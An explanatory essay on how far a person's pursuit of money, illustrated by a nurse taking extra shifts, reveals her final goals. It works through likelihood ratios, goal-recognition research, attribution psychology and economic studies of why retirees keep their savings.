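Few people would dispute that money is useful, since even someone who wants a contemplative life has rent to pay. It is less clear that people therefore seek money, because getting it can damage their other ends, as in Thorstad's example of robbing a bank. Ana gives up her Saturdays for extra wages, which is a small loss to a nurse saving for a trip and a large one to a nurse who wants silence. The pay is useful to both, but the shift may be worth taking for only one of them, just as the junction train suited three of the four possible favourites.

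### Four ends and one shift

Suppose the colleague has narrowed the list to four ends, all equally likely: giving her children a good start, travel, giving to charity, and a contemplative life. The colleague guesses how likely Ana would be to accept a shift under each, and Bayes' rule supplies the rest:

| End | Before | Chance of accepting, given the end | After a yes | After a no |
|---|---|---|---|---|
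| Children | 25% | 90% | 32% | 9% |
| Travel | 25% | 85% | 30% | 13% |
| Charity | 25% | 90% | 32% | 9% |
| Contemplative life | 25% | 20% | 7% | 70% |

Ana's agreeing to the shift makes the contemplative life much less likely to be her final goal, because the shift would get in its way. The other three ends were equally likely before she answered and are still almost equally likely.

One way to measure how far her answer moves the colleague's beliefs is to take the logarithm of each end's new probability divided by its old one, weight it by the new probability, and add up the results:

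$$\sum_g P(g\mid\text{yes})\,\log_2\frac{P(g\mid\text{yes})}{P(g)}$$

For the junction train, where four equal possibilities became three, this formula gives the same 0.42 bits as before. For Ana's yes, it gives 0.16 bits. If the colleague already knew that Ana didn't want a contemplative life, her yes would change the probabilities of the other three ends from 33.3% each to 34.0%, 32.1% and 34.0%. That change amounts to about 0.0005 bits, or a two-thousandth of the information gained by learning how a fair coin landed.

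James Hawthorne sets out the law of likelihood, the principle that only differences in probability count, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Likelihood Ratios, Likelihoodism, and the Law of Likelihood*. Under this law, the absolute size of the probabilities doesn't matter. If one result is a thousand times more probable than another under each of two hypotheses, the two results are equally strong evidence for one hypothesis over the other.

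The argument therefore doesn't need its second premise to hold reliably. People often fail to seek what would help them because they are tired, didn't hear about the offer or couldn't face the paperwork, but the argument still works if these lapses have little to do with their ends. Suppose Ana is too tired to work a third of the time, whatever her ends, and otherwise answers as before. Her chances of saying yes drop to 60%, 57%, 60% and 13%. If she says yes, the colleague still ends up with the same probabilities as in the table, because all four chances fell by the same proportion.

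Hawthorne notes that the classical school of statistics, associated with Fisher and with Neyman and Pearson, rejects the law of likelihood. But a classical test wouldn't make Ana's yes more informative. If we ruled out travel as her end whenever she accepted a shift, we would be wrong 85% of the time when travel was her end.

The philosopher Ian Hacking had a different doubt about the law that bears his name. According to *Measurement of Statistical Evidence* (2022), he came to think that a given likelihood ratio needn't mean the same strength of evidence in different applications. The paper argues that calibration can fix this. The problem matters less here, where the ratios between three of the four ends are all close to 1, than it would if the colleague wanted to compare Ana's shifts with, say, a medical test.

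A more practical difficulty is that the colleague's 85% is an average over the trips the colleague has imagined. Hawthorne describes statisticians and philosophers, called likelihoodists, who compare only hypotheses that fix an exact probability for what was observed. "Ana wants to travel" doesn't fix one, because it could mean a weekend in the next town or a year around the world, and her chance of accepting a shift depends on which she has in mind. The average could easily be 80% or 92%, and at 92% a yes would favour travel over the children.

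### Saying yes and saying no

If Ana turns the shift down, the probability that she wants a contemplative life rises from 25% to 70%. By the formula above, her refusal gives 0.64 bits of information, four times as much as accepting would.

The difference comes from how surprising each answer is. The colleague thinks there is a 71% chance that Ana will say yes and a 29% chance that she will say no. Weighted by those chances, the possible changes in any end's probability have to balance, or the colleague should have changed it before she answered. So the probability of the contemplative life can fall by 18 percentage points after a yes only if it would rise by about 45 after a no. An answer that almost everyone would give can't move beliefs very far, because the opposite answer is too unlikely to balance a large change.

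A refusal helps a little to distinguish ends that a yes barely separates. Someone whose end is their children has a 90% chance of saying yes and a 10% chance of refusing, while for someone whose end is travel the chances are 85% and 15%. A refusal therefore favours travel over children by 1.5 to 1, while a yes favours children by only 1.06 to 1.

The monk and his inheritance are a starker example. If 99 in 100 people without a vow of poverty would accept an inheritance, but only 30 in 100 people under one would, then accepting is evidence against a vow by 3.3 to 1, while refusing is evidence for a vow by 70 to 1.

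Refusals are this informative only where people have few other reasons to refuse. In the version in which Ana is too tired a third of the time, her no raises the probability that she wants the contemplative life to only 41%, because tired people say no whatever their final goals are. The starting probability matters too. If the colleague had begun by giving the contemplative life 5%, and had split the rest evenly among the other goals, a no in the original example would raise it to about 27%, so Ana would still probably want something else.

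### Do the shifts add up?

The colleague may reply that one shift is weak evidence but Ana has taken dozens. Weak evidence can add up. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Inductive Logic* describes a theorem showing that the probabilities of false hypotheses very probably approach zero as evidence accumulates.

Applying the theorem won't show whether Ana wants the money for her children or for charity. She has a 90% chance of accepting a shift under either goal, so the likelihood ratio stays at 1 however many shifts she accepts.

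Children and travel do differ. If each offer is an independent occasion, then to get from even odds to ten to one the colleague needs $n$ acceptances, where

$$\left(\frac{0.90}{0.85}\right)^n \geq 10, \quad\text{so}\quad n \geq \frac{\ln 10}{\ln(0.90/0.85)} \approx 40.3.$$

The colleague would therefore need 41 acceptances in a row to reach odds of ten to one. But on these figures, a nurse who works for her children refuses one offer in ten, and each refusal cancels about seven acceptances. With refusals included, reaching those odds typically takes about 210 offers, or about four years at one offer a week.

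Adding up many acceptances also compounds any error in the estimates. If the colleague guessed the two figures the wrong way round, 41 acceptances would give ten-to-one odds in favour of the wrong end. Nobody knows a friend's chance of accepting a shift to within five percentage points, so the colleague has no good reason to trust a conclusion that depends on a five-point gap.

Ana's shifts aren't independent either. She probably didn't reconsider her priorities each Saturday. If she decided in January to take whatever the hospital offered, the colleague has seen the result of one decision 41 times, and the ratio is still 1.06. A persuasive ward manager or a rent rise would also affect many shifts at once.

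### Money stands between the shifts and the end

Even a colleague who followed Ana for years could learn only so much about her final goals. *Ultimate ends may be easily hidable behind convergent subgoals* (Benson-Tilsen, 2022) gives the example of a farmer. Someone who sees the farmer turn the earth, sow seed, pull up weeds, spray for pests and put up fences becomes more and more sure that the farmer is trying to grow crops, but may not learn whether the farmer means to eat the crops or sell them. The aim of growing crops "screens off" the purpose behind it, which means that once an observer knows the farmer is trying to grow crops, the steps towards that aim reveal nothing more about the purpose.

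For Ana the condition would be

$$P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{wants money},\,g) = P(\text{accepts}\mid\text{wants money})$$

for every end $g$. Her end affects whether she wants more money, and wanting money affects whether she takes the shift, but her end has no other influence on her answer.

The figures in the table fit this pattern. Suppose Ana accepts 95% of shifts if she wants more money and 5% if she doesn't. Suppose too that she wants more money with probability 17/18 if her final goal is to help her children or a charity, 16/18 if it is to travel, and 3/18 if it is to live a contemplative life. Her chances of accepting a shift are then 90%, 90%, 85% and 20%, as in the table.

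If Ana agrees to one shift, the probability that she wants more money now rises from 74% to 98%, but the probability that her end is the children rises only from 25% to 32%. If she told the colleague that she wanted more money, and the colleague believed her completely, the probabilities would be 32% for the children, 30% for travel, 32% for charity and 6% for a contemplative life, almost the same as after one shift. However many more shifts she takes, they can't raise the odds of children against travel above 17 to 16.

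Shogenji and Roche (2014), in *Dwindling Confirmation*, prove that evidence weakens as it passes along a chain of this kind. If an observation supports one hypothesis, that hypothesis supports a second, and the first screens off the observation from the second, then the observation supports the second less than it supports the first. The result holds for any measure of support that meets a weak version of the law of likelihood.

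Screening off is never perfect in real life. Ana may want the night shift partly because she likes the ward, not just for the pay. Benson-Tilsen also notes that pursuing an aim can obstruct a final goal. A farmer who grows crops where a hateful regime will seize them evidently doesn't have the overriding goal of starving that regime. For much the same reason, we can remove the contemplative life from the list of Ana's possible final goals.

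Fungibility closes off another source of information, the particular form of the thing that a person seeks. Benson-Tilsen distinguishes being able to swap one form for another from being able to use one in place of another. Two lumps of gold do the same jobs, but holding one doesn't make it easy to get the other out of a river a thousand miles away. Money is the other way round. Shekels won't pay for a taxi in Brazil, but their owner can change them for money that will. Either property is enough to loosen the link between the form and the end. A person can earn in whatever form is easiest and convert it later, so everything that could motivate the pursuit of one form could also motivate the pursuit of another. (The link survives where conversion is a nuisance, as when a traveller picks up some local notes at the airport.)

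In another of Benson-Tilsen's examples, a medieval farmer needed a different resource for each task, such as food for his ox, wood for his stove and a river for his mill. A neighbour who saw him chopping wood could guess that he wanted a fire. But Ana pays for food, heating and flour out of the same wages, so a neighbour who sees her leave for work can't tell which of them she is short of.

Benson-Tilsen admits that the picture of steps leading to an aim, and the aim leading to an end, is a simplification. Farmers use oil both to grow crops and to drive them to market, so it makes no sense to ask which steps towards the oil field served which purpose. Ana's wages likewise go into one account. If she wants both a good start for her children and a long trip, no particular Saturday's work is for one rather than the other.

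### Shared steps in goal-recognition software

Software that infers goals from actions has used the same idea. *Landmark-Based Approaches for Goal Recognition as Planning* (Pereira, Oren and Meneguzzi, 2019) describes methods that use "landmarks", the steps that every plan for a goal has to include. One method weights each landmark by one over the number of candidate goals that need it, so a step shared by many goals counts for less.

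They illustrate this with a robot hand that stacks lettered blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD, starting from a jumble in which E sits on A. The hand has to lift E off A to spell any of the three words, so being ready to lift it has a weight of 1/3. Putting E on D is needed only for RED and BED and has a weight of 1/2, while putting R on E is needed only for RED and has a weight of 1. By this measure, if a person's possible ends were children, travel and charity, earning money would have a weight of 1/3, and the weight would fall with every added end that needs money.

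Pereira and colleagues can guarantee that the right goal ranks first only when no candidate goal is a stage on the way to another. If one is, any method that ranks goals by how close the person has come to them will favour the nearer goal until the person goes past it. Suppose the colleague's list includes having money as well as buying a flat. While Ana saves, she is always closer to having money than to having the flat, so such a method would rank having money first until the day she paid the deposit.

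*Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* (2024) uses another measure, "worst-case distinctiveness", which is the largest number of steps that someone can take before revealing their goal. If Ana's plans for her children, her travels and her charity would all begin with the same 200 shifts, an observer could watch all 200 without learning which goal she was working toward.

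### Why the shared steps are the ones people see

Seeking money reveals little about a person's final goals, and this matters more because money-seeking is common. Benson-Tilsen argues that people tend to pursue subgoals that many others share, and compares this to the inspection paradox, a puzzle about buses.

Buses arrive at random, one every six minutes on average, and passengers turn up at a steady rate. A bus that comes after a gap of more than six minutes is overcrowded. The bus company counts buses and finds that only about a third are overcrowded. The passengers complain that most of them travel on overcrowded buses. Both are right, because an overcrowded bus carries more people. (For random arrivals the exact shares are 37% of buses and 74% of passengers.)

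Most kinds of subgoal may be informative even if the ones people usually notice are not. Suppose each of the 20 people on a ward seeks money and one other thing that nobody else there seeks, such as a boating licence or a set of violin strings. Together they have 21 kinds of subgoal, and all except money would reveal something particular about the person seeking it. But 20 of their 40 pursuits are for money, so a colleague who notices one at random has an even chance of noticing the least informative kind. The real chance is higher, because earning money takes many more hours than buying violin strings.

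Benson-Tilsen offers this as an analogy and doesn't count anyone's actual subgoals. The analogy doesn't change how strong the evidence from any given shift is, but it explains why an observer who has seen a lot of Ana may still know so little about her ends, because most of what people do in front of their colleagues is what nearly anyone would do.

### What the shifts may show instead

Accepting shifts can be better evidence of Ana's character and circumstances than of her final goal. Benson-Tilsen allows that how someone pursues an aim can reveal how they think, which may go along with what they want, though he calls the category a placeholder.

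Patience is one candidate. *Goal Recognition Design for General Behavioral Agents using Machine Learning* represents people who favour the present by multiplying a reward that is $t$ steps away by $1/(1+kt)$, where a larger $k$ means less patience. Suppose one more shift would complete the price of a trip that is a year off. The trip is worth 10 to Ana and the shift costs her 2. With time measured in months, she should accept if

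$$\frac{10}{1+12k} > 2,$$

which is true for any $k$ below 1/3. If the colleague knew about the trip, Ana's yes would show that she isn't very impatient. A nurse with a $k$ of 1 would refuse, because she would value the distant trip at less than 1.

Ana's yes, though, shows only that she is fairly patient or that she wants something soon, and a colleague who doesn't know about the trip can't tell which. The same impatient nurse would take the shift for something equally good next month, which she would value at 5. To tell the two apart, the colleague would need to see what Ana does with the money.

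Years of seeking money are better evidence of an end that is far off or has no clear finishing point. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) makes a similar point about artificial agents. Survival is useful to a machine that only has to fetch a coffee until the coffee arrives, while an agent with broader goals would have subgoals on a much larger scale and over a much longer time. Similarly, if Ana has taken every shift for ten years and saved the pay, she is unlikely to be saving for something as small as a bicycle.

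A distant end needn't be a grand one. Ana might hope to found a clinic in another country, or she might only want to be sure of keeping what she already has, as Hobbes suggested of people who go on acquiring power. After ten years of shifts, a nurse who dreads another winter without heating could have saved as much as one who is planning a clinic.

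## Which details of the seeking do carry information

Two people who seek money for different ends may differ in how much they want, what they give up for it, and what form they keep it in. The nurse who dreads the cold and the nurse who is planning a clinic could work identical rotas for ten years, until one buys a boiler and the other signs up for evening classes in Portuguese. A colleague who looked beyond the number of shifts might have told them apart sooner.

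### What the chosen option has and the others lack

Jones and Davis argued in *From Acts to Dispositions* (1965) that observers learn about a person from the effects of a choice that the rejected options would not have had. Suppose two hospitals offer Ana the same pay, but only one has a nursery for staff children. If she picks that one, the pay can't explain her choice, so the nursery probably does. If that hospital is also the only one by the sea, she may have picked it for either reason, so her choice is weaker evidence for each.

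Jones and Davis also held that observers learn little about a person from effects of an action that everyone desires. If Ana had simply taken the better-paid of two similar jobs, the colleague would have learned almost nothing about her, because most nurses would have done the same.

Good manners hide people's characters in a similar way. The textbook chapter *Inferring Dispositions Using Causal Attribution* describes Tess, who shakes a stranger's hand and says that it's nice to meet them. She may be friendly, or she may only be following custom. If she stuck out her tongue and walked away, the stranger would have a much better reason to call her unfriendly than the handshake gives for calling her friendly. Jones, Davis and Gergen tested this idea in a 1961 role-playing study.

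Jern, Lucas and Kemp (2017), in *People learn other people's preferences through inverse decision-making*, tested in detail the claim about effects that the options don't share. They gave 43 students 47 cards, each showing a bag of candy that somebody had chosen and any bags that the person had passed over. The chosen bag always included candy X. The students ranked the cards by how strongly each choice suggested a liking for X.

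The researchers compared this order with the predictions of a model that works like inverse planning for a single choice. A simplified version shows how it works. Each candy is worth either 1 or 2 points to the person, and 1 is somewhat more likely. Before the person chooses, the probability that X is their favourite, or ties for it, is 62%. The choice then changes that figure:

| Bag taken | Bags passed over | Probability that X is a favourite |
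|---|---|---|
| X and A | X and B | 62% |
| X and A | B | 65% |
| X | A | 73% |
| X | A, and another with B | 77% |

In the first row, X is in both bags, so the choice shows nothing about X. The evidence is stronger when X is the only thing in the bag and when the person has passed over more alternatives.

The students' average order had a rank correlation of 0.98 with the full model's. They put the cards with X in every bag near the bottom. They also ranked low a card on which someone took X and three other candies instead of a single candy, which almost anybody would do. The card they judged to be the strongest evidence showed someone giving up a bag of four candies to get X alone.

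Another model used only the probability of the choice if X were the favourite, and left out its probability if X were not. Its ranking correlated with the students' at −0.51. So the students were weighing rival explanations, at least when a card listed them.

In a second experiment, Jern and colleagues repeated and extended a study by Newtson (1974), in which people saw two choices and judged which was better evidence of a preference. Their model predicted the results, including one that earlier theories couldn't explain. Jones and Davis's theory lists several principles but has no clear rule for when they conflict, whereas Bayes' rule combines all the evidence at once. Jones and Davis's claim about effects that the options don't share has therefore held up well, as a special case of a more general calculation. Jern and colleagues didn't test the claim about effects that everyone desires,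 because they didn't tell the students which candies people like more.

It is harder to apply to Ana. The cards showed every bag on offer, but her colleague rarely knows what she turned down.

### What she will give up

Thorstad hopes to be paid every month and admits that he might sometimes bend his scruples, but he wouldn't rob a bank even if he could get away with it. That limit shows that he has goals a robbery would damage. But since nearly everyone refuses to rob banks, it barely distinguishes him from other people.

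Smaller sacrifices can better distinguish people with different final goals. Suppose the hospital offers Ana a shift on the evening of her daughter's school concert. The colleague guesses there is a 10% chance she would accept if her final goal is a good start for her children, and a 60% chance if it is travel. Accepting would then favour travel by 6 to 1, or 2.6 bits, whereas accepting an ordinary shift favoured the children by only 1.06 to 1. Declining would favour the children by 90 to 40, or 2.25 to 1.

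The concert is informative because missing it would bother a devoted parent much more than it would a keen traveller. A sacrifice that everyone dislikes about equally, such as working a tenth night shift in a row, shows how badly Ana wants the money but not what she wants it for.

Jern and colleagues found a similar split between strength and direction when they asked another 42 students to rank choices between electric shocks. A person who accepts shocks X and A together, when they could have had B alone, must find both X and A fairly bearable. A person who picks X when the alternatives are A or B may find all three terrible and X slightly less so. The first choice is better evidence of how well the person tolerates X, and the second of whether they mind X least. (The model's predictions matched the students' rankings at 0.90 on the first reading and 0.93 on the second, so the experiment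 doesn't clearly show which question people were answering.)

The colleague also has to decide which question matters. To learn Ana's final goal, the colleague should look for sacrifices that would set back one possible goal without affecting the others.

### How much is enough

Wanting some money is different from wanting as much as possible. Thorstad points out that evidence many agents would pursue power doesn't show how much of it they would pursue. He suggests that most people would find ruling the world unappealing even if they could do it.

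Suppose Ana has four equally likely reasons to save: £6,000 for her brother's debts, £9,000 for a long trip, £40,000 for the deposit on a flat, or £300,000 to retire at fifty. If she stops taking extra shifts when she has £9,000, the trip is the obvious explanation, and the colleague has gained up to 2 bits. If she carries on past £10,000, the colleague can rule out the debts and the trip, a gain of 1 bit. In the comparison of children with travel, forty-one ordinary shifts in a row gave about 3.3 bits, and only if the colleague's guesses were exactly right.

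This method requires the colleague to know roughly what each goal costs. It also assumes that Ana pursues one goal at a time. If she wants to pay her brother's debts and then travel, she will stop at £15,000, which matches nothing on the list. The most useful observation, where she stops, comes last, and some people never stop, such as those who keep their savings throughout retirement.

### Which form, and whose esteem

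Money is poor evidence of a person's final goals because it is easy to exchange, so forms of it that are harder to exchange are better evidence. Benson-Tilsen gives two examples. A traveller who gets a few hundred dollars' worth of local currency on arriving in a foreign country is probably planning small purchases there, since cash is convenient for those. Someone who buys gold to keep at home may be guarding against the collapse of ordinary money.

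Ana's hospital might let nurses take their overtime as pay or as extra leave. If she would choose leave with a probability of 50% if her final goal is travel but only 5% if it is charity, then choosing leave favours travel by 10 to 1, while choosing pay would favour charity by less than 2 to 1. Where she puts her pay could also be informative. Money in her current account could be for anything, but if she puts it into a pension that she can't touch until she is sixty, she isn't saving it for next summer's trip.

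The form matters even more with standing. Benson-Tilsen remarks that status and power are much harder to carry from one setting to another than people tend to think. If so, it is more informative to see whose esteem Ana seeks than to see that she seeks esteem. Her efforts to please the ward manager show little, because the manager writes the rota and every nurse on the ward has a reason to please her. But suppose Ana keeps volunteering for the dull paperwork of a consultant who chooses nurses for a clinic abroad. His good opinion is little use for buying a flat, so working abroad becomes a likelier end. (She may also just like the consultant.)

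### What the money buys

Spending usually reveals more about a person's ends than earning does, because it exchanges money, which could serve almost any end, for something that serves fewer. Suppose Ana gets a bonus, and her four possible ends are still her children, travel, charity and a contemplative life, all equally likely. Suppose each end has its own typical use for a bonus, and that she would choose the use typical of her actual end 85% of the time and each of the other three 5% of the time. Learning how she used the bonus then gives about 1.15 bits of information about her end, whichever use she chose, compared with 0.16 bits from learning that she agreed to an ordinary shift.

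Her lunch in the hospital canteen would be almost no help in working out which kind of nurse she is, since all four kinds eat there. People seem to have some sense of which purchases to ask about. In *People use inverse planning to rationally seek social information from objects*, Hurwitz and Schachner told participants that a stranger had chosen one object from each of two sets, but hid the choices. Participants then decided which choice they would rather see to learn about the stranger. The researchers concluded that people make such decisions rationally.

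Still, what Ana buys may itself be a means to something else. If she buys a flat, she may want to live in it, rent it out, or give her brother somewhere to sleep. A car gets her to choir, to the airport and to work, where she earns more money.

Ana may also have worked the overtime for something other than what she buys with the pay. If she spends it on her daughter's school shoes, she would probably have bought them out of her ordinary wages anyway. The overtime then paid for whatever she couldn't otherwise have afforded, perhaps her singing lessons. To find out, the colleague has to compare what she buys with what she would have bought without the extra shifts, and a bank statement shows only what she buys.

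### Scoring the steps

Pereira and colleagues use their landmark weights, under which a step that $n$ candidate goals need counts for $1/n$, to give each goal a score:

$$\frac{\text{total weight of its landmarks reached so far}}{\text{total weight of all its landmarks}}.$$

If all four of Ana's ends need money, "has money" has a weight of 1/4. Suppose each end also needs two steps of its own. For the children, these are enrolling a child at a school and seeing the child through it, and each has a weight of 1. Every end's landmarks then add up to 2.25, and the scores are:

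| Landmarks reached | Children | Travel | Charity | Contemplative life |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Has money | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| Has money and has enrolled a child at a school | 0.56 | 0.11 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Money raises all four scores equally, while the school raises only one. A measure of informative steps should behave this way, but the score has some odd features.

The scores can credit a goal for conditions that were met before the observed actions began. In the researchers' own example, a robot hand stacks blocks to spell RED, BED or SAD. After the hand has lifted E off A and put it on D, RED scores 0.58, SAD 0.44 and BED 0.42. SAD scores higher than BED even though BED needs E on D and SAD needs A there, largely because S was free on the table before the hand moved. Likewise, if having a passport were a landmark for travel, Ana would get credit for the passport her parents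 arranged when she was twelve.

The method also uses no starting probabilities, and it doesn't account for how many people take a step without their end requiring it. So the school is weaker evidence than its weight suggests. The law and ordinary decency lead most parents to send their children to school, whatever else they want. If 99% of parents who live for their children and 97% of parents who live for travel enrol them, enrolment favours the first end by only 1.02 to 1. Choosing an expensive school on the far side of town would be better evidence. If 20% of the first group and 2% of the second would pay for it, that choice favours the first end by 10 to 1.

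Pereira and colleagues' software can also rule out a goal when someone irreversibly destroys something the goal requires. If Ana lets the only deadline for her daughter's scholarship pass, the software could stop counting the scholarship among her possible goals. That wouldn't show that she never wanted it, because she may have forgotten the date.

### Skill, constraint and custom

Thorstad knows that his conscience stops him from robbing a bank, because he has stipulated that he would get away with it. Someone watching him walk past the bank can't tell whether his conscience stops him or he just doesn't know how to open a safe.

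Skill also affects the form people choose. Benson-Tilsen's beginner carpenter can practise sawing on almost any pine, while a master has exact requirements but also knows how to adapt a design to a different wood. A master who insists on maple therefore probably has a particular piece in mind, whereas a beginner who buys maple may have taken whatever the shop had left.

Constraints and customs can produce the same details as final goals. If the hospital cancels all overtime, Ana stops at £9,000 whether she wanted a trip or a flat. In a family that gives gold at weddings, a drawer full of gold is poor evidence that anyone fears a currency collapse.

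Often the colleague can't tell whether one of these other causes was at work, but can guess how common it is. Suppose the ward manager pushes 40% of nurses into taking their overtime as leave, whatever they want, and the rest choose as before. A nurse whose end is travel now takes leave with a probability of

$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.70,$$

and a nurse whose end is charity with a probability of

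$$0.4 + 0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.43.$$

Leave was a very good clue when it favoured travel by 10 to 1, but a fairly common outside cause is enough to reduce that ratio to 1.6 to 1, which makes leave a poor clue.

Mistakes also make a person's goals harder to infer. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (2015) points out that a few actions often can't identify a single set of preferences, because people have false beliefs and biases. Ana might take leave because she wrongly thinks the tax office would keep most of the pay. In such cases the paper's model keeps a range of explanations open, as people do when asked to explain these choices, and Ana's colleague should do the same.

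Ana might also choose these details in order to mislead. Benson-Tilsen argues that an agent with something to hide can follow the same plan as an agent whose goals nobody objects to. If Ana were secretly saving to leave for a rival hospital, she could still talk about school fees and pin a brochure above her desk. Both are easy to do, but a parent who misses the concert gives up something that matters to her, so that detail is harder to fake.

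Many psychologists think people underestimate how much circumstances affect behaviour. *Correspondence Bias* describes a general tendency to infer stable traits from behaviour even when circumstances leave a person few options. It also reports that making information about the circumstances easier to process helps the people most prone to this error avoid it. Jones (1979), in *The rocky road from acts to dispositions*, conceded that the methods of earlier experiments could have produced some of their results, though he didn't think this explained the tendency away.

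Walker, Smith and Vul (2022) argue that the classic results don't show an error. They say researchers judged people by a standard that wrongly assumes circumstances and character each determine behaviour completely. In their view, a person under pressure might still have acted otherwise, so what they did remains some evidence about them. The leave example partly supports this. Even with a pushy manager, taking leave favours travel by 1.6 to 1, so the colleague should think travel a little more likely, but would be wrong to keep treating the evidence as 10 to 1.

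## Why retired people keep their savings: a case from economics

Ana's colleague has little evidence beyond a rota. Economists who study saving can follow thousands of people for years, with records of their wealth, health and bills, but they have still found it hard to tell what older people want their money for.

Many retired people keep their savings, although in the life-cycle model, the standard account in economics, people save while they work and spend those savings in retirement. De Nardi, French and Jones (2009), in *Why do the Elderly Save*, tracked the wealth of single American retirees, including their homes. Among those who were about 74 in 1996 and in the top fifth by income, median wealth that year was $170,000. Ten years later, the median for those still alive was $190,000.

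Part of this is an illusion, because poorer people tend to die earlier. Across all incomes, median wealth for people of that age fell by $16,000 over the ten years, from $60,000 to $44,000. But those who survived all ten years had started with a median of $84,000, so theirs fell by $40,000. The puzzle is greatest among people with high incomes, who run down their wealth more slowly than others.

Older people may keep their savings in case they live a long time or need care. About one in five Americans aged 65 will die before 75, and another one in five will reach at least 90 (Lockwood 2018, *Incidental Bequests and the Choice to Self-Insure Late-Life Risks*). Over half of 50-year-olds will live in a nursing home at some point, and a year in a private room cost about $84,000 in 2010. Medicaid, the American public programme for people with little money, generally pays for a nursing home only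 after residents have used up nearly all their savings. Older people may also want to leave something to their children or to a cause. Or they may like being wealthy, a possibility that the economist Christopher Carroll raised about the very rich.

### One dollar, two purposes

Suppose two widows, Edith and Joan, are each deciding whether to spend or save one more dollar. Each has a one-in-four chance of needing nursing care before she dies. Edith doesn't want to leave money to anyone, but she dreads a Medicaid nursing home. An extra dollar saved would be worth 8 to her if she needed care and nothing if she didn't. Joan has already saved enough for the plainer care she would be content with, so her extra dollar would go to her son whether or not she needed care. She values that at 2.

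| | Needs care (1 in 4) | Doesn't need care (3 in 4) | Average value of the saved dollar |
|---|---|---|---|
| Edith | 8 | 0 | 2 |
| Joan | 2 | 2 | 2 |

Each widow should save the dollar if spending it today would be worth less than 2 to her. Anyone who saw only their bank balances could not tell them apart, so the likelihood ratio would be 1. If neither needs care, both leave the dollar behind, although only Joan wanted to.

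In 2002 Dynan, Skinner and Zeldes, in *The Importance of Bequests and Life-Cycle Saving in Capital Accumulation*, made this argument about households in general. They compared savings to traveller's cheques, which people take on holiday just in case and mostly bring home. To see how much a wish to leave a bequest would add to saving, they built a model with two periods, ages 30 to 60 and ages 60 to 90, and added one consideration at a time. The figures are the percentages of income that people save:

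| | Ages 30–60 | Ages 60–90 |
|---|---|---|
| Uncertain lifespan only | 10.0 | −11.3 |
| Uncertain earnings and medical costs as well | 14.0 | −3.6 |
| A wish to leave a bequest as well | 15.2 | 0.6 |

In the model, the wish to leave money to heirs was deliberately made strong enough that, on its own, it would lead people to leave about six times their annual earnings. It still raised the younger group's saving rate by only 1.2 percentage points, because people were already saving in case they lived long, had a low income or faced large medical bills. If they don't need the money for these things, it goes to their heirs anyway.

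This may explain why people's answers about saving look inconsistent. In a 1998 American survey, close to half of households thought leaving an inheritance was important or very important. Yet only 8% named their estate or their children as a reason for saving, while 45% named retirement. Dynan and colleagues point out that a household can value leaving a bequest and also know that it would save nearly as much without that motive.

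They concluded that it is "not useful or even possible" to divide people's wealth in advance into a part for their own old age and a part for their heirs. That is right if economists can observe only wealth. The studies that made more progress examined other choices that Edith and Joan would make differently.

### People without children

If parents save to leave money to their children, they should keep more of their savings than childless people do. In the 1980s the economist Michael Hurd found that households with and without children saved and left bequests in similar ways. He also estimated a model of saving that included a bequest motive and, according to De Nardi and colleagues, found no support for a large one.

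The comparison between parents and childless people isn't decisive, because many childless people also want to leave money. In the survey data Lockwood used, more than half of them said that leaving an inheritance was somewhat or very important. The two groups also differ in other ways, such as their use of paid care, which is more common among childless people because children often look after their parents.

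These differences can cancel out. Suppose Joan had no son and valued leaving a dollar to a charity at 1. With nobody to look after her at home, she might have a one in two chance of needing paid care, and a dollar might be worth 3 to her if she needed it. The average value of a saved dollar would again be 2. So the similarity between parents and the childless is only weak evidence that parents don't care about bequests.

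### Taking the medical bills away

De Nardi and colleagues asked whether medical costs alone could explain the saving. They used a survey of Americans who were at least 70 when it began in 1993 and 1994 and followed 3,259 single retirees until 2006.

They first estimated how health, survival and medical bills vary with age, sex and income. Then they simulated retirees who faced those risks and chose how much to spend each year. They adjusted the simulated retirees' preferences, such as patience and dislike of risk, until the median wealth of each simulated group was as close as possible to that of the matching group in the survey.

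In the model, average out-of-pocket medical spending rises from $1,100 a year at age 75 to $9,200 at 95. It also rises with income. At 95, someone in the lowest fifth by income can expect to pay $1,700 a year and someone in the highest fifth $15,800, which gives people with high incomes more reason to hold on to their savings.

The researchers then removed these bills from the model. Median wealth in the top fifth fell from $170,000 at age 74 to $130,000 at 84 with the bills, and to $60,000 without them. The simulation followed the same people throughout, so the early deaths of the poor don't distort these figures. When the researchers kept the average bill but removed the uncertainty about its size, wealth hardly changed. The simulated retirees were saving mostly for bills they expected, and less for the chance of larger ones.

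De Nardi and colleagues also added a wish to leave a bequest to their model. Their estimates implied that people start to leave money once they can spend about $36,000 a year on themselves, and that they then leave 88 cents of each further dollar. But these estimates were very imprecise, and the model without a bequest motive fitted the survey about as well and predicted very similar wealth shortly before death. The researchers attribute this to having too few rich people in their sample. Even the top fifth had an average income of only about $20,000 a year and a median wealth below $200,000.

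So medical costs are enough to account for the median retiree's saving, but the study doesn't show whether bequests matter as well. Lockwood found the same when he fitted his own model to median wealth alone. The model fit about as well without a bequest motive as with one, because a stronger fear of medical costs can make up for a weaker wish to leave money.

### Asking about situations people haven't faced

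A survey can offer people a choice that life hasn't offered them. Ameriks, Caplin and colleagues (2007), in *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living*, designed what they called strategic survey questions for this purpose, which ask people what they would do in a situation that the question describes. (The *Journal of Finance* published a revised version in 2011.)

In a question of this kind, Edith and Joan might imagine that they have one year to live, will need nursing care for all of it, and have $100,000 to divide between a better nursing home and their heirs. Edith would spend all the money on the nursing home, while Joan would leave a good part to her son. Their answers differ because the question removes the uncertainty that otherwise lets them save the same dollar for both purposes.

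The researchers combined the answers with a model of spending in retirement that included a measure of "Medicaid aversion", how much people dislike the prospect of care that Medicaid pays for. In *The Joy of Giving or Assisted Living* they report that this aversion is widespread and that strong bequest motives are too common to ignore. Economists had tended to ignore these motives because caution could explain the same behaviour.

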